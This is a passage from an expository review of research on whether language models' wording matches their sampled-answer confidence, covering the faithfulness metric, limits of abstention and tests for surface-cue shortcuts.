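### Whether a model's words match its confidence

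A person who asks a question only once can't see how much a model's answers vary, but the model could indicate this in its wording. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured how well it does so. They defined confidence in an answer as the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict it. A second model rated decisiveness, meaning how certain the answer sounds, from 0 to 1. For a reply with one claim,

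faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

A model might answer, without hedging, that the bridge engineer was born in 1841, while 18 of the 20 new answers give other years. The original answer then has a decisiveness of 1, a confidence of 0.1 and a faithfulness of 0.1. If the answer had been "I'm really not sure, but perhaps 1841", with a decisiveness of 0.2, its faithfulness would have been 0.9.

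Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to each level of confidence when scoring models, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They almost never hedged, even when their answers varied widely. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions that included many obscure subjects. But the models' hedging was only weakly related to how much their answers varied, and they often hedged answers they gave consistently.

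The measure can overstate confidence when a model sometimes abstains. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any date, so the formula as written counts it as agreement. If the 20 new replies contained 15 abstentions and five different dates, a main reply giving a sixth date would get a confidence of 0.75. The scores also leave out questions on which the main reply was an abstention. These made up about 1% of the total with the ordinary prompt and up to 10% with the others.

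Later researchers have kept the basic measure. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores each claim in a reply separately, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to individual reasoning steps. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on replies hedged to match how consistent the models' sampled answers are.

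Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They prefer hedging to abstaining because confidence separates right from wrong answers too poorly. In their simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, using abstention to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold 52% of the correct answers. Hedging would keep those answers available, but the user would have to check them. Hedging also wouldn't flag a false date that the model gives every time, because the model would count as confident under their definition.

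This kind of confidence differs from the ratings in Kumaran's experiments. Those ratings predicted whether a model would keep an answer it had already given, whereas faithfulness compares an answer's wording with the model's answers in other runs. A model could give a different date in each run and still consistently keep the one it had just given.

### Could abstention be a response to surface cues?

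A model might abstain on questions about obscure people because its training examples showed abstentions on such questions, without estimating whether it knows the answer. Yona and colleagues warn that a model trained to express uncertainty could learn this kind of shortcut, such as always hedging when a prompt contains a rare name.

As noted earlier about probes, a classifier may predict a model's errors just by recognising a question's topic or format. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) develop this objection in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They estimate how well such features of the question predict errors, and attribute only the remaining accuracy to the model's self-knowledge. Tests that use questions nobody can answer, including some in the commit-abstain study, are especially open to this objection because the correct response doesn't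 depend on what a particular model knows.

The four-phase experiment avoids that problem because every question had a correct answer among its options. The team also compared confidence with three other predictors of GPT-4o's abstentions. On a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate would and 1 means predicting perfectly, confidence scored 0.106, question difficulty 0.019, ten numerical summaries of the question's meaning together 0.017, and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text 0.005.

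These controls are evidence against a simple shortcut based on topic or difficulty, but they are fairly crude. The ten summaries captured only 23% of the variation in a small language model's representations of the questions, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions. Confidence did not explain most of the variation in abstention.

Measurements of Gemma 3's activations provide a stronger control. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the activations contained almost no usable information about the model's token probabilities or its later rating. That information became available only after the model had processed the options. A shortcut based on the question alone can't easily explain this, although one based on the options could. The result also may not carry over to the question about the engineer's birth date, which has no options.

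Confidence and surface cues may also work together, since an unfamiliar name could lower a model's confidence and so make it abstain. Steering confidence would change the abstention rate in that case too, so it can't show what normally sets the confidence. A better test would teach a model some obscure birth dates, using text that avoids the usual wording of a question, and then ask about those people and about similar people whose dates it hadn't learned. If the model abstained less only on the dates it had learned, surface cues in the questions could not explain the difference. Repeating each question before and after training would also show whether learning a date makes the model answer every time or only more often.
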